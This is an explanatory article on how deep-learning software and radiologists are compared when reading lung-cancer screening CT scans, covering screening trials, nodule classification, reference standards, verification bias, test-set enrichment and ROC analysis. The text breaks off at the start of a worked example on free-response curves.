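# Comparing radiologists and deep-learning software on lung-cancer screening scans

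## Screening trials, lung nodules and what the software does

Lung-cancer screening means scanning people who have no symptoms but are at high risk of lung cancer, nearly always because they have smoked for decades. The aim is to find tumours while a surgeon can still remove them, since most lung cancers found through symptoms are already too advanced for that. Screening uses low-dose chest CT, which delivers 1.6 millisieverts of radiation, compared with 7 for a conventional chest CT, according to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer*. The same review reports that screening reduced lung-cancer deaths by about 20% in two large randomised trials, the American NLST and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON.

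Radiologists read lung-cancer screening scans, and deep-learning software can now read them too. Developers train this software by adjusting a very large number of values until its output matches the labels on a set of labelled examples. Several screening trials kept their scans and followed the participants for years, so researchers know which scans came from people who turned out to have cancer. They can give the same scans to radiologists and to the software and count which is right more often. The software has been right more often in a number of these tests, but that doesn't establish that it would read scans in a real screening programme at least as well as radiologists do. That depends on how the trials worked, what decisions follow from a scan, and which part of the job the software does.

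### Many nodules, few cancers

A reader (the radiologist or software interpreting the scan) looks mainly for nodules, which are small rounded spots in the lung, up to 3 cm across. Most are harmless. Many are lymph nodes inside the lung, and others are benign growths or the remains of old infections. On a single scan, a small cancer can look much like any of these.

*Results of initial low-dose computed tomographic screening for lung cancer* (Church, Black and colleagues, 2013) reports on the first round of the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), in which 26,309 people had a low-dose CT. Radiologists called 7,191 of the scans (27.3%) positive. Only 270 of the people with positive scans (3.8%) had lung cancer.

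Nodule size accounts for much of the gap. In just over half of the positive scans, the largest nodule measured 4 to 6 mm, and about one in 200 of these people had cancer. The share was 12% when the largest nodule measured 11 to 20 mm and 41% when it was above 30 mm. Small nodules still matter, because a fifth of the 270 cancers were in people whose largest nodule measured 10 mm or less. False alarms can also lead to further scans and surgery. After a positive result, more than 5,000 people had at least one further chest CT and 297 had a surgical procedure, 90 of them without a confirmed cancer.

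Most current guidelines therefore classify scans as negative, indeterminate or positive. Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe what follows each result in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, a recommendation from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. After a negative result, which as many as 80 to 85% of people receive, the participant returns for the next routine scan, usually a year later. An indeterminate result, which 10 to 20% receive, leads to an early repeat scan after one, three or six months. A positive result leads to referral to a team of specialists, who discuss what further tests or treatment the person needs. The NLST had no indeterminate group, which is one reason its share of positive scans was so high.

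The early repeat scan is meant to detect growth, which is hard to see by eye. A nodule that doubles in volume becomes only 26% wider. For a 6 mm nodule, that is about 1.6 mm, which is within the ±1.7 mm spread that Snoeckx and colleagues cite between people measuring the same nodule by hand. They prefer software that measures volume.

### The trials whose scans researchers reuse

The NLST enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 at 33 American centres between August 2002 and April 2004. All had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack-year is one pack a day for a year). Half were assigned to three annual low-dose CT scans and the other half to chest X-rays. Under the trial's rules, a CT scan was positive if it showed any non-calcified nodule with a longest diameter of 4 mm or more.

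The Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial (DLCST) was far smaller, with 4,104 current and former smokers aged 50 to 70. Enrolment ran from May 2004 to June 2006, and the CT half then had four more annual rounds, ending in March 2010 (Kaerlev, Iachina and colleagues, 2012, *CT-Screening for lung cancer does not increase the use of anxiolytic*). Participants with non-calcified nodules of 5 to 15 mm had a repeat scan after three months, and those with larger or growing nodules were referred.

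NELSON, in the Netherlands and Belgium, took its baseline scans between April 2004 and December 2006, according to *Influenza season influence on outcome of new nodules in the NELSON study*. The trial's main report, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020), covers 13,195 men and 2,594 women. The half assigned to screening had scans at the start and after 1, 3 and 5.5 years. NELSON's radiologists judged nodules by volume, and a systematic review, *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening*, gives the threshold for a positive scan as 500 cubic mm, roughly 10 mm across. The difference from the NLST rule is reflected in the results *To Screen or not to Screen* reports: 40.4% of people with a final positive result in NELSON had lung cancer, against 3.8% in the NLST.

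The Multicentric Italian Lung Detection trial (MILD) enrolled 4,099 people from September 2005 to January 2011. Its CT group of 2,376 had a scan every year or every two years, according to *Pleural plaques in lung cancer screening by low-dose computed tomography*, and nodules above 60 cubic mm counted as abnormal. Despite the trial's name, all its participants came from one institute in Milan. *Fully automated calcium scoring predicts all-cause mortality at 12 years* reports that the trial was planned for 10,000 people at many centres but lacked enough money and local support.

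The UK Lung Cancer Screening trial (UKLS) was a pilot of screening with a single scan. Field, Duffy and colleagues (2015) report in *UK Lung Cancer RCT Pilot Screening Trial* that it randomised 4,055 people with an estimated five-year lung cancer risk of at least 5%, and had scanned 1,994 of them by July 2014. Two radiologists read every baseline scan, and a third settled disagreements. People with nodules above 500 cubic mm were referred immediately, and 32 of these 64 people had cancer. There were nine more cancers among 472 people with nodules of about 50 to 500 cubic mm, and one among 479 people with smaller nodules.

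The newest archive comes from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, a European trial that began in 2020 and is still running. Its organisers planned to enrol 24,000 participants to find out whether people with a negative first scan can safely wait two years for the next one, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU project report on CORDIS. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025), a study of the trial's baseline scans, reports that nodules of 100 to 300 cubic mm are classed as indeterminate and larger ones lead to referral. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) says on its page *4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN* that 80% of first scans at the Heidelberg site were normal, 17% called for a repeat after three months and 3% were potentially positive. The centre expects results in 2027.

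Researchers often combine these archives. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a model trained on 16,077 nodules from the NLST, 1,249 of them malignant, and tested on baseline scans of 4,146 people from the Danish trial, MILD and NELSON. The trials had different admission criteria and different reporting requirements for radiologists, and those differences carry over into the data.

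### From a nodule to a decision

American programmes mostly sort nodules with Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's categories for screening findings and their follow-up. Silva, Milanese and colleagues (2020), in *Lung cancer screening by nodule volume in Lung-RADS v1.1*, set out the 2019 version. For a solid nodule on a first scan it works like this:

- Below 6 mm (113 cubic mm), the scan is in category 1 or 2 and the person returns in a year.
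- From 6 to 8 mm (113 to 268 cubic mm), it is in category 3, with a repeat scan after six months.
- Above that, it is in category 4A or 4B, which means an early recall or a diagnostic work-up.

Different size limits apply to nodules that are not solid. A purely hazy nodule, through which the lung structure is still visible, stays in category 2 up to 30 mm. For a part-solid nodule, the size of the solid core separates category 3 from category 4. The 2022 version also lets radiologists move a nodule up to category 4X if it looks suspicious, for instance if spikes radiate from its edge. Snoeckx and colleagues note that radiologists agree only moderately on when to do so.

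Silva and colleagues applied the 2019 volume limits to 1,248 MILD participants who would have qualified for the NLST. Within a year, cancer appeared in one of 1,006 people with a negative scan, one of 107 with an indeterminate scan and 13 of 135 with a positive scan. The categories therefore separate risk, but the rates are uncertain because there were only 15 cancers.

The thresholds of 100 and 300 cubic mm, common in Europe, come from NELSON data. In *Lung cancer probability in patients with CT-detected pulmonary nodules*, Horeweg, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2014) estimated the probability of cancer by nodule volume in 7,155 participants. It was 0.6% for those with nodules of up to 100 cubic mm, not significantly different from the 0.4% for those with no nodules. For nodules between 100 and 300 cubic mm it was 2.4%, and they advised an early repeat scan. From 300 cubic mm upwards, they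 advised immediate diagnostic tests. For a spherical nodule, the two thresholds correspond to diameters of about 5.8 and 8.3 mm.

"Indeterminate" therefore has no fixed meaning. A round 10 mm nodule led to a repeat scan in the Danish trial but would lead straight to referral in 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. Researchers who test readers on "indeterminate nodules" have to state which size range they used, because a wider range includes more nodules that can be classified by size alone.

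Another approach is to calculate the probability that a nodule is cancerous. The PanCan model, also known as the Brock model, does this with a regression formula from a screening study, the Pan-Canadian Early Detection of Lung Cancer Study. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* (van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, 2017) compares the model with eleven human readers and lists the inputs of the full version. Three describe the person: age, sex, and whether a parent or sibling had lung cancer. The others come from the scan: the nodule's longest diameter, its type (solid, part-solid or non-solid), whether it is in an upper lobe, whether it has spiky edges, how many other nodules there are, and whether the lungs show emphysema.

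The formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The calculation is transparent and repeatable, but somebody still has to look at the scan. In van Riel and colleagues' study, an experienced radiologist had to judge nodule type, emphysema and spiky edges before the model could calculate a probability. The International Lung Screen Trial and the British Targeted Lung Health Check programme both use the model to decide on follow-up.

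### Four tasks for software

Reading a screening scan involves several jobs, and a program that does one of them well may not do the others at all.

Finding nodules is the oldest task for software. The program searches the whole scan and marks spots worth checking. A second kind of program traces a nodule's outline and computes its volume, and can also compute growth if an earlier scan is available. A third kind estimates the risk that a nodule is cancer. It usually receives a small block of the image around a nodule that a person or another program has already found, so it doesn't score nodules that were missed. Finally, some programs score the whole scan, giving one number for the person's chance of having or developing lung cancer, without needing anyone to mark a nodule first.

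The first detection programs were rule-based. Engineers specified what a nodule looks like, such as a compact bright blob of a certain size and roundness, and the program flagged anything that matched. Blood vessels seen end-on also match that description, so engineers had to add more measurements to exclude them. Convolutional neural networks replaced most of this in the mid-2010s. These networks pass the image through many layers of small filters, which they learn from labelled scans, so no engineer has to specify roundness or brightness. The leading entries in LUNA16, a public nodule-detection contest, already used them. They also made the third and fourth tasks practical, because a network can learn from the outcome, cancer or no cancer, without a list of suspicious signs.

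More than 15 commercial products for nodule analysis are cleared for the European market, according to LUNA25, a later contest in the same series. When Snoeckx and colleagues surveyed screening guidelines in 2025, none included a deep-learning risk score in its rules, though prospective tests were under way.

Published studies often don't distinguish clearly between these tasks. Das (2026), in *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI*, mapped 278 studies and criticises the use of "prediction" for very different things. Das counted 216 that dealt with cancer or nodules already on the scan, and only seven that dealt with a person's future risk. A claim that software "beats radiologists at lung-cancer screening" may rest on the third task alone, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme has to do all of them and then decide what happens next.

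### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Researchers score a reader by comparing each call with whether the person was later found to have cancer. The table shows the first NLST round as an example, excluding 67 people whose cancer status remained unknown.

| Radiologist's call | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 270 | 6,911 |
| Negative | 18 | 19,043 |
| Total | 288 | 25,954 |

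Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader called positive, here 270 of 288 (93.8%). Specificity is the share of non-cancers that the reader called negative, here 19,043 of 25,954 (73.4%).

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other, because a reader can raise one and lower the other by moving the threshold for a positive call. The threshold in use, with the sensitivity and specificity it gives, is the operating point. In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) applied Lung-RADS to the first-round NLST results in place of the trial's 4 mm rule. With no change in the images or in anyone's skill, the share of non-cancers called positive fell from 26.6% to 12.8%, and sensitivity fell from 93.5% to 84.9%. On the counts in the table, that is roughly 3,600 fewer false alarms and about 25 more cancers called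 negative.

Which of the two is better depends on how one weighs a delayed diagnosis against unnecessary scans and operations. Software that produces a risk score has no operating point until someone picks a threshold. Many studies therefore report the AUC, a single figure that summarises performance across all thresholds, but a screening programme has to choose one.

### From a test score to a screening programme

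Suppose the software scored higher than the radiologists in a study. The conclusion that it would read screening scans at least as well as they do depends on five premises.

1. The cases and their labels are sound. The choice of scans does not favour one side, and the scans labelled "cancer" and "no cancer" really are what the labels claim.
2. The measured difference is not chance. Another group of radiologists, or another few hundred scans, would have given much the same result.
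3. The humans read under fair conditions. In the NLST, radiologists looked at a participant's earlier images when there were any. A test that shows them less than they would have at work measures something other than their usual performance.
4. The result carries to other populations. Smoking history, scanners and the mix of nodules vary from place to place, and only 28.4% of the studies in Das's map checked their model on outside data.
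5. Test accuracy predicts what happens in a programme. There the software works at a fixed threshold, on scans of which about one in a hundred comes from someone with cancer, and radiologists and patients respond to its output.

A study can satisfy some of the premises and fail others. If it fails one, its conclusion about the software may still be true, but the higher score is no longer a good reason to believe it.

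## How test scans are chosen and how their true status is known

A CT scan alone is rarely enough to determine whether a nodule is cancer, so researchers score readers against another source, called the reference standard. If the reference standard lists a cancer as benign, a reader who recognised the cancer is marked wrong. The choice of cases matters just as much, because a reader can do very well on one set of nodules and much worse on another set from the same trial.

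### Three sources for the right answer

The most reliable reference standard combines biopsy with follow-up. Pathologists confirm the cancers under the microscope. Researchers count a nodule without a biopsy as benign if it disappears, stays the same size for years or never leads to a lung cancer diagnosis.

A quicker method is to use an expert panel, in which several experienced radiologists judge each scan and researchers treat the majority view as the truth. In *Development and clinical application of deep learning model for lung nodules screening*, three experts, each with more than 20 years of experience, independently graded 582 cases. The researchers treated any grade that at least two experts agreed on as the truth, and scored an algorithm and nine other radiologists against it. Researchers who tested software as a first reader on UKLS scans also used a panel.

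The easiest option is to reuse marks that radiologists made while building a public database. In *The Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms on Automatic Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Li, Vilmun and colleagues (2019) noted that most deep-learning studies of lung nodules used one such database, LIDC-IDRI, for both training and testing. They searched for studies that tested on other data and found 26.

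How researchers need to establish a scan's true status depends on what they are testing. Dodd, Wagner and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules*, set out what different detection tasks require. To test whether software finds nodules, or picks out people who have a nodule above some size, researchers need only expert marks, not diagnoses. To test whether it finds cancers, they need to know from later tests who had cancer. If the software also has to locate the cancer, they need to know which nodule was cancerous.

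Even for the simpler tasks, a panel's rules can determine the result. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026), software had a sensitivity of 86%. The researchers had classified nodules by largest diameter, whatever their density, while the software measured only solid nodules and the solid parts of part-solid ones. Under the 2025 European criteria, which also use the solid part, the 14% of nodules counted as missed were all negative.

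A more basic limit of both panels and database marks is that the study treats the experts' judgment as correct even when it is wrong. If the software finds a real nodule that the experts overlooked, the study counts a false positive, and if it ignores a blood vessel that they mistook for a nodule, the study counts a miss. The software can still outscore individual radiologists, since the study scores them against the same experts, but this only shows that it agrees with the experts more often than those radiologists do. Such a study cannot show that the software is better than the experts themselves.

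### Radiologists' marks in LIDC-IDRI and LUNA16

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from seven American academic centres. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes how four thoracic radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first round, each worked alone and marked nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules and other abnormalities. In the second, each saw the others' marks, without names, and could keep, change or delete their own without having to reach agreement.

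Of the 2,669 spots that at least one of the four radiologists marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 (34.7%) that way, even after seeing one another's marks. They disagreed partly because the organisers deliberately left "nodule" undefined. The organisers thought the word covers a spectrum of abnormalities that may be impossible to define in words, so each radiologist had to decide how nodule-like a spot was.

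An earlier experiment, *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009), shows how much the choice of panel and voting rule can change a test score. Four experienced thoracic radiologists independently read 25 scans and marked 63, 62, 20 and 54 nodules of 3 mm or more. The researchers then treated two or three of them as the panel and scored the others against it. The same 25 scans contained from 15 to 89 "true" nodules, depending on who was on the panel and how many votes a nodule needed. The table shows the effect on the score of the radiologist who had marked 63 nodules, with the other three as the panel. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

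| Votes needed from the panel | "True" nodules | Found by this radiologist | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 78 | 50 (64%) | 13 |
| At least two of three | 43 | 35 (81%) | 28 |
| All three | 15 | 15 (100%) | 48 |

The radiologist's 63 marks are the same in every row, and a program with the same marks would get the same three scores. The radiologist misses a third of the nodules and raises few false alarms under the loosest rule, but misses none and gets three out of four marks wrong under the strictest.

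*Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes the test set for LUNA16, a public nodule-detection contest. The organisers took the 888 LIDC-IDRI scans with thin enough slices and counted a nodule as real if at least three of the four radiologists had marked it. This gave 1,186 nodules. Requiring only one radiologist's mark would have given 2,290, and requiring all four would have given 777. The organisers ignored anything a program flagged that only one or two radiologists had marked as a nodule, or that any of them had marked as a tiny nodule or another abnormality. This is a sensible way to deal with disagreement, but it removes 1,104 doubtful nodules from the test, and these are probably harder than the rest.

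Setio and colleagues averaged the output of several contest entries and reached a sensitivity of 96.9% at one false positive per scan, which means the combined program found nearly all the nodules that most of the radiologists had agreed on. The figure does not measure how well the program finds nodules that the radiologists missed, or how well it detects cancer.

The organisers examined the false positives at a stricter setting, where the combined program produced 222, or one for every four scans. Research scientists removed obvious errors, such as ribs and blood vessels, and marks close to something the radiologists had already annotated. Four expert readers judged the remaining 127. At least one reader accepted 108 of these as nodules of 3 mm or more. At least three readers, the number the contest required to count a nodule as real, accepted 69, nearly a third of the original 222.

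This second look somewhat favored the software, because it is easier to confirm a nodule that someone points out than to find it in a whole scan. It also couldn't reveal nodules that both the radiologists and the software had missed. Still, the contest score had counted these 69 finds against the software, and another group of humans had to correct that. Their correction is also an expert opinion, with the same limit as the first one.

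Another weakness of LUNA16 as a test was that all its labels were public, so teams could tune their programs to these particular scans. The organisers asked teams without their own training data to train on nine tenths of the scans, test on the remaining tenth and rotate until they had tested on every scan. One team with excellent results had to withdraw because a bug kept its network from resetting properly between rotations, so the network was tested on scans it had already trained on.

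LIDC-IDRI is even weaker as a reference for cancer diagnosis. The radiologists rated how likely each larger nodule was to be malignant, but these ratings are subjective. The database has diagnoses for only 268 of the 1,018 scans, and these are recorded for each patient without being matched to particular nodules. According to the review *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, several studies of malignancy software nevertheless used the radiologists' ratings for comparison, without a definitive reference standard. Software that does well in such a study is good at predicting radiologists' ratings, whether or not those ratings are correct.

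### Biopsy, follow-up and verification bias

Biopsy doesn't have this limit, but few nodules are biopsied. Dodd and colleagues point out that many nodules never go to biopsy or surgery, and that when a person has several, often only one does. Doctors biopsy what looks suspicious, so the radiologists' reading influences whose true status becomes known. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

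Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 20 have cancer. Radiologists call 100 scans positive, including 16 of the cancers, and only these 100 people have a biopsy. The radiologists' real sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%. If researchers keep only the people who had a biopsy, sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the four missed cancers aren't in the data. Specificity appears to be zero, because the radiologists called every benign case in the data positive.

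Researchers could instead keep all 1,000 people and assume that those without a biopsy are healthy. The estimated specificity is then about right, but sensitivity still appears to be 100%. If software flags two of the four missed cancers, both count as false alarms. This verification bias favours whoever read the scans first, which in the screening trials means the radiologists.

Follow-up removes most of the bias because everyone eventually gets a label, whatever the first reading was. The NLST, for example, identified the 18 cancers among people with negative first-round scans because it followed them too.

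Whether a nodule is labelled benign or cancerous can also depend on the length of follow-up. Nodules are commonly called benign after two years without growth, but a slow cancer can meet that requirement. In the Danish cases that van Riel and colleagues used to compare the PanCan model with human readers, the cancer diagnosis came 20.5 months after the scan on average, but in one case it took 86 months. The benign nodules in this study had about ten years of follow-up. Two nodules that had counted as benign throughout the screening rounds later turned out to be cancers, and the researchers moved them to the cancer group.

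With only about 60 cancers among the 300 nodules, changing two labels can shift an AUC near 0.8 by up to about 0.03. Some published differences between software and radiologists are hardly larger.

Very long follow-up creates a different problem, because a cancer label based on a late diagnosis partly tests whether a reader can predict future cancer. If someone is diagnosed seven years after a scan, the nodule may have been malignant all along, or it may have become malignant later. In the second case, the scan showed no cancer for a reader to recognise. The tumour may even have started elsewhere in the lung, so researchers who label individual nodules have to check that its position matches the nodule's.

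Labels based on outcomes are valuable because they can reveal mistakes that all the readers share. RSNA's *AI Predicts Lung Cancer Risk* shows two such cases from the Danish trial. Both a deep-learning program and a group of clinicians rated a 5 mm nodule as benign, but it grew on later scans and was cancer. Both also suspected a 29 mm lesion, but the person had pneumonia. If a panel had set the labels from the same images, it might well have made the same two mistakes, and the study would then have scored every reader as correct.

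The Danish test cases include only nodules that the trial's own radiologists marked, a limitation that even ten years of follow-up doesn't remove. If the radiologists missed a cancer on one scan and marked it on the next, the study used the later scan, and if they never marked it, the test excludes it. The test can therefore measure whether software judges known nodules better than radiologists do, but not whether it finds cancers they missed. Within that limit, the labels are about as good as they can be in screening research.

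### The same readers with two groups of benign nodules

Good labels don't settle which cases belong in the test. Van Riel and colleagues' study is the clearest example of how much depends on this, although the software in it was the PanCan formula and not a neural network. They selected 300 participants of the Danish trial in three groups, with one nodule each:

- **Cancers.** All 60 participants in whom the trial's radiologists had marked a nodule that proved malignant. These nodules averaged 15 mm.
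- **Random benign nodules.** 120 participants with a benign nodule of any size, picked at random. The average was 6 mm, and most of the nodules were small and solid.
- **Size-matched benign nodules.** 120 participants with a benign nodule, picked at random but with a preference for nodules above 10 mm. The average was 12 mm.

After the two changes of label, there were 62 cancers, 120 random benign nodules and 118 size-matched ones.

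Eleven people from eight institutions in five countries read the scans: four experienced radiologists, five radiology residents and two pulmonologists. They scored each nodule from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be malignant. The researchers calculated the PanCan probability for the same nodules. They also tried a shorter version of the formula that used only sex, nodule size, location and spiky edges, and another that used only size. The table gives the AUC for each. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate cancers from benign nodules perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

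| Reader | Against random benign nodules | Against size-matched benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| PanCan, short version | 0.920 | 0.695 |
| PanCan, full version | 0.932 | 0.706 |
| All eleven humans, average | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| Four radiologists, average | 0.919 | 0.844 |
| Seven residents and pulmonologists, average | 0.905 | 0.804 |

The formula did slightly better than the humans when the benign nodules were chosen at random, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.184). When the benign nodules were size-matched, the humans did far better (P < 0.001), and ten of the eleven were individually significantly better than the formula. The cancers, the humans and the formula were the same in both comparisons, so whether the formula appeared to match radiologists depended on which benign nodules were used.

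Size explains most of this, as the row for size alone shows. When the cancers average 15 mm and the benign nodules 6 mm, size alone gives an AUC of 0.918, which is better than the average human reader's. The rest of the formula adds only 0.014. Matching the cancers and benign nodules by size makes size much less useful, and the formula depends on little else, so its AUC falls by 0.226, compared with only 0.091 for the human readers.

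The formula's median probability of cancer was 0.4% for random benign nodules and 4.6% for size-matched benign ones, a more than tenfold increase. The humans' median score rose only from 2 to 5, while their median for cancers was 50.

Besides size, the humans mainly used the nodule's edge and its surroundings. Seven of them also filled in a checklist of visible features. By majority vote, 32% of the cancers had spiky edges and 23% had distortion of the surrounding lung, compared with 3% and 6% of the size-matched benign nodules. A well-defined border was more common in the benign nodules (55%) than in the cancers (16%). Of these features, the PanCan formula includes only spiky edges. Van Riel and colleagues add that what makes a nodule look suspicious is probably more complex than any such list.

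Even after size matching, the cancers were 3 mm larger on average, which is why size alone scored 0.687 and not 0.5. This difference helped both the formula and the humans. The formula also had a small advantage of its own because the researchers, following its rules, set its score to zero for completely calcified nodules and for typical lymph nodes next to a lung fissure, which are almost always benign. Up to 33 of the 120 random benign nodules and up to 23 of the 118 size-matched ones were one of these two types. Without this rule, the formula's result against size-matched nodules might have been even lower.

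The choice of benign nodules could also change how individual readers ranked. The reader with the highest AUC of the eleven against random benign nodules (0.950) had the lowest against size-matched ones (0.771).

Cancers can reasonably be compared with either random benign nodules or benign nodules of similar size. Random benign nodules resemble what a screening programme finds, so they show how well a reader sorts the whole mixture. But programmes already sort nodules by size, using Lung-RADS or the European volume limits. The size-matched comparison is more useful to anyone considering adding a risk score to these rules, because it shows what the score contributes beyond a measurement. The organisers of the LUNA25 contest chose size-matched nodules of 5 to 15 mm. Peeters, Obreja and colleagues report in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*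 (2026) that the best algorithm had an AUC of 0.78 and 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. Both figures are well below the 0.932 of a simple formula in the Danish study, but the LUNA25 nodules were much harder to tell apart.

### A neural network on Danish scans

If the formula did worse because it ignored most of what a nodule looks like, software that learns from the images should do better. Venkadesh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*. They trained a network on nodules from the NLST and tried it on three sets of nodules from the Danish trial.

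The largest set had all 883 nodules, including 65 cancers. The network's AUC on it was 0.93 and PanCan's was 0.90, a difference that was barely statistically significant (P = 0.046). The other two sets used the same design as van Riel and colleagues' study. Each had 59 cancers, plus 118 randomly chosen benign nodules in one set and 116 size-matched ones in the other. With the random benign nodules, the network's AUC was 0.96 and the thoracic radiologists' was 0.90 (P = 0.11). With the size-matched ones, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.82, respectively (P = 0.26).

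The network relied on more than size. Its AUC fell by 0.10 when the benign nodules were larger. The radiologists' AUC fell by a similar amount (0.08), and the PanCan formula's fell far more. Radiologists outperformed PanCan on size-matched nodules, but they did not have that advantage over the network, which was trained on images.

It is less clear whether the network was better than the radiologists. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 59 cancers, chance could have had a large effect on the results. For the size-matched nodules, the difference of 0.04 (P = 0.26) is compatible with the network being anywhere from about 0.03 worse than the radiologists to about 0.11 better. Venkadesh and colleagues call the performance "comparable", which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that they proved the two equal.

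The human scores in this study are probably those from 2017. Both studies used four thoracic radiologists, five residents and two pulmonologists, and both took scans from the same trial, with the same two kinds of benign nodules. The sets differ by only a few cases, and the radiologists' AUCs are close to the earlier 0.919 and 0.844. Reusing old readings is a reasonable way to save work and doesn't affect the network's score, but it would mean that the two studies contain only one measurement of human performance. If these eleven people were better or worse than their colleagues elsewhere, both comparisons would be off in the same direction.

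The Danish results also show that comparing two programs' AUCs means little unless both programs scored the same nodules. The same formula, PanCan, got different AUCs on nodules from the same trial. Van Riel and colleagues cite an earlier test that gave 0.834, Venkadesh and colleagues found 0.90 on all 883 nodules, and the 2017 study found 0.932 and 0.706 on its two selections. Van Riel and colleagues note that such results depend heavily on which nodules researchers include, for example on how many are small and almost certainly benign.

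### What changes when a third of the cases are cancers

In each of these comparisons with human readers, about a third of the nodules were cancers, compared with about 7% of all nodules in the Danish trial. Only about one in a hundred people who come for a first screening scan has cancer. Researchers enrich their test sets, meaning they raise the share of cancers, because reading scans takes a lot of time. To include 62 cancers at the first-screening rate, van Riel and colleagues would have needed about 6,200 scans and about 68,000 readings by their eleven readers. With the enriched set, the readers did 3,300.

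In principle, enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, because neither depends on how many cancers there are for each non-cancer. What does change is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that really are cancer. If p is the share of cancers among the cases, it is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

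Take a reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, first in an enriched test and then in a screening programme:

| | Enriched test: 300 cases, 100 cancers | Screening: 10,000 people, 100 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers called positive | 90 | 90 |
| Non-cancers called positive | 40 of 200 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| Positive calls that are cancer | 90 of 130 (69%) | 90 of 2,070 (4%) |
| Negative calls that are not cancer | 160 of 170 (94%) | 7,920 of 7,930 (99.9%) |

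The reader is equally good in both columns. In the test, 69% of positive calls are right, but in the programme only 4% are, because it scans far more healthy people for each person with cancer. To reach 69% in the programme, the reader would need a specificity of about 99.6%. The 4% is realistic, since it is close to the 3.8% in the first NLST round.

Negative calls become more reliable in the programme, but this is weak evidence of a reader's skill, because a reader who called every scan negative would be right 99% of the time and would miss every cancer.

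An enriched set is therefore good for comparing readers, because they all face the same cases and there are enough cancers to tell a better reader from a worse one. It can't show how many people a screening programme would recall for further tests, how many of them would have cancer, how many operations would be unnecessary, or whether a risk score of 20% means that one in five such nodules is cancer. Others can work out some of these figures if a study publishes the underlying counts, but *Artificial intelligence in lung cancer diagnostic imaging*, a review of studies from 2018 and 2019, found that these counts often weren't available.

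The calculation also assumes that people read the same way when a third of the cases are cancers as when almost none are. They might become more suspicious once they notice how many cancers there are. Van Riel and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect is minimal, but say that little such research exists. Dodd and colleagues raise the related concern that radiologists who know they are being studied may behave differently than they do in the clinic.

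Applying the specificity from a size-matched test to a screening programme causes a more serious problem. The large benign nodules in such a test are the most likely to cause false alarms, while most people in a programme have only small nodules or none, and nearly any reader will call their scans negative. A specificity of 80% on size-matched nodules could therefore correspond to a much higher one among everyone screened, in which case the 1,980 false alarms in the table would be a large overestimate. To find the real number, researchers have to test the reader on an unselected series of screening scans.

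## Measuring readers and algorithms on the same cases

The second premise is that the measured difference is not due to chance. To test this, researchers need a score for each reader and an estimate of how much the result would change with other radiologists or other scans.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a reader scores five nodules from 0 to 100 for how suspicious they look. The two cancers get 70 and 40, and the three benign nodules get 60, 30 and 10. With a threshold of 50, the reader catches one of the two cancers and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 35, the reader catches both cancers and still raises only one false alarm.

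The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) shows the result for every possible threshold. Its vertical axis is sensitivity, and its horizontal axis is the share of benign cases called positive, which is 1 minus specificity. For the five nodules, it passes through these points:

| Scores called positive | Sensitivity | Benign nodules called positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
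| 70 | 50% | 0% |
| 60 and above | 50% | 33% |
| 40 and above | 100% | 33% |
| 30 and above | 100% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The curve's height is 0.5 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it, the AUC, is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

Counting pairs also gives 0.83. Pairing each of the two cancers with each of the three benign nodules makes six pairs, and the cancer has the higher score in five of them. In the sixth, the cancer scores 40 and the benign nodule 60. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

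The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so researchers can compare a radiologist who rarely gives a score above 50 with a program that produces probabilities between 0 and 1. But the AUC doesn't measure whether those probabilities are right. A program that gave every cancer a 3% risk and every benign nodule a 2% risk would have a perfect AUC of 1.

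### Free-response curves for detection

When readers score whole scans, ROC analysis does not account for where they saw something suspicious. If a person has cancer in the left lung and a reader gives the scan a high score because of a harmless nodule in the right lung, the score counts as correct. To test detection, researchers instead ask readers to mark each suspected nodule and rate their confidence in each mark. The free-response curve plots the share of real nodules found against the average number of false marks per scan.

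Take a program that searches four scans containing five nodules in total:

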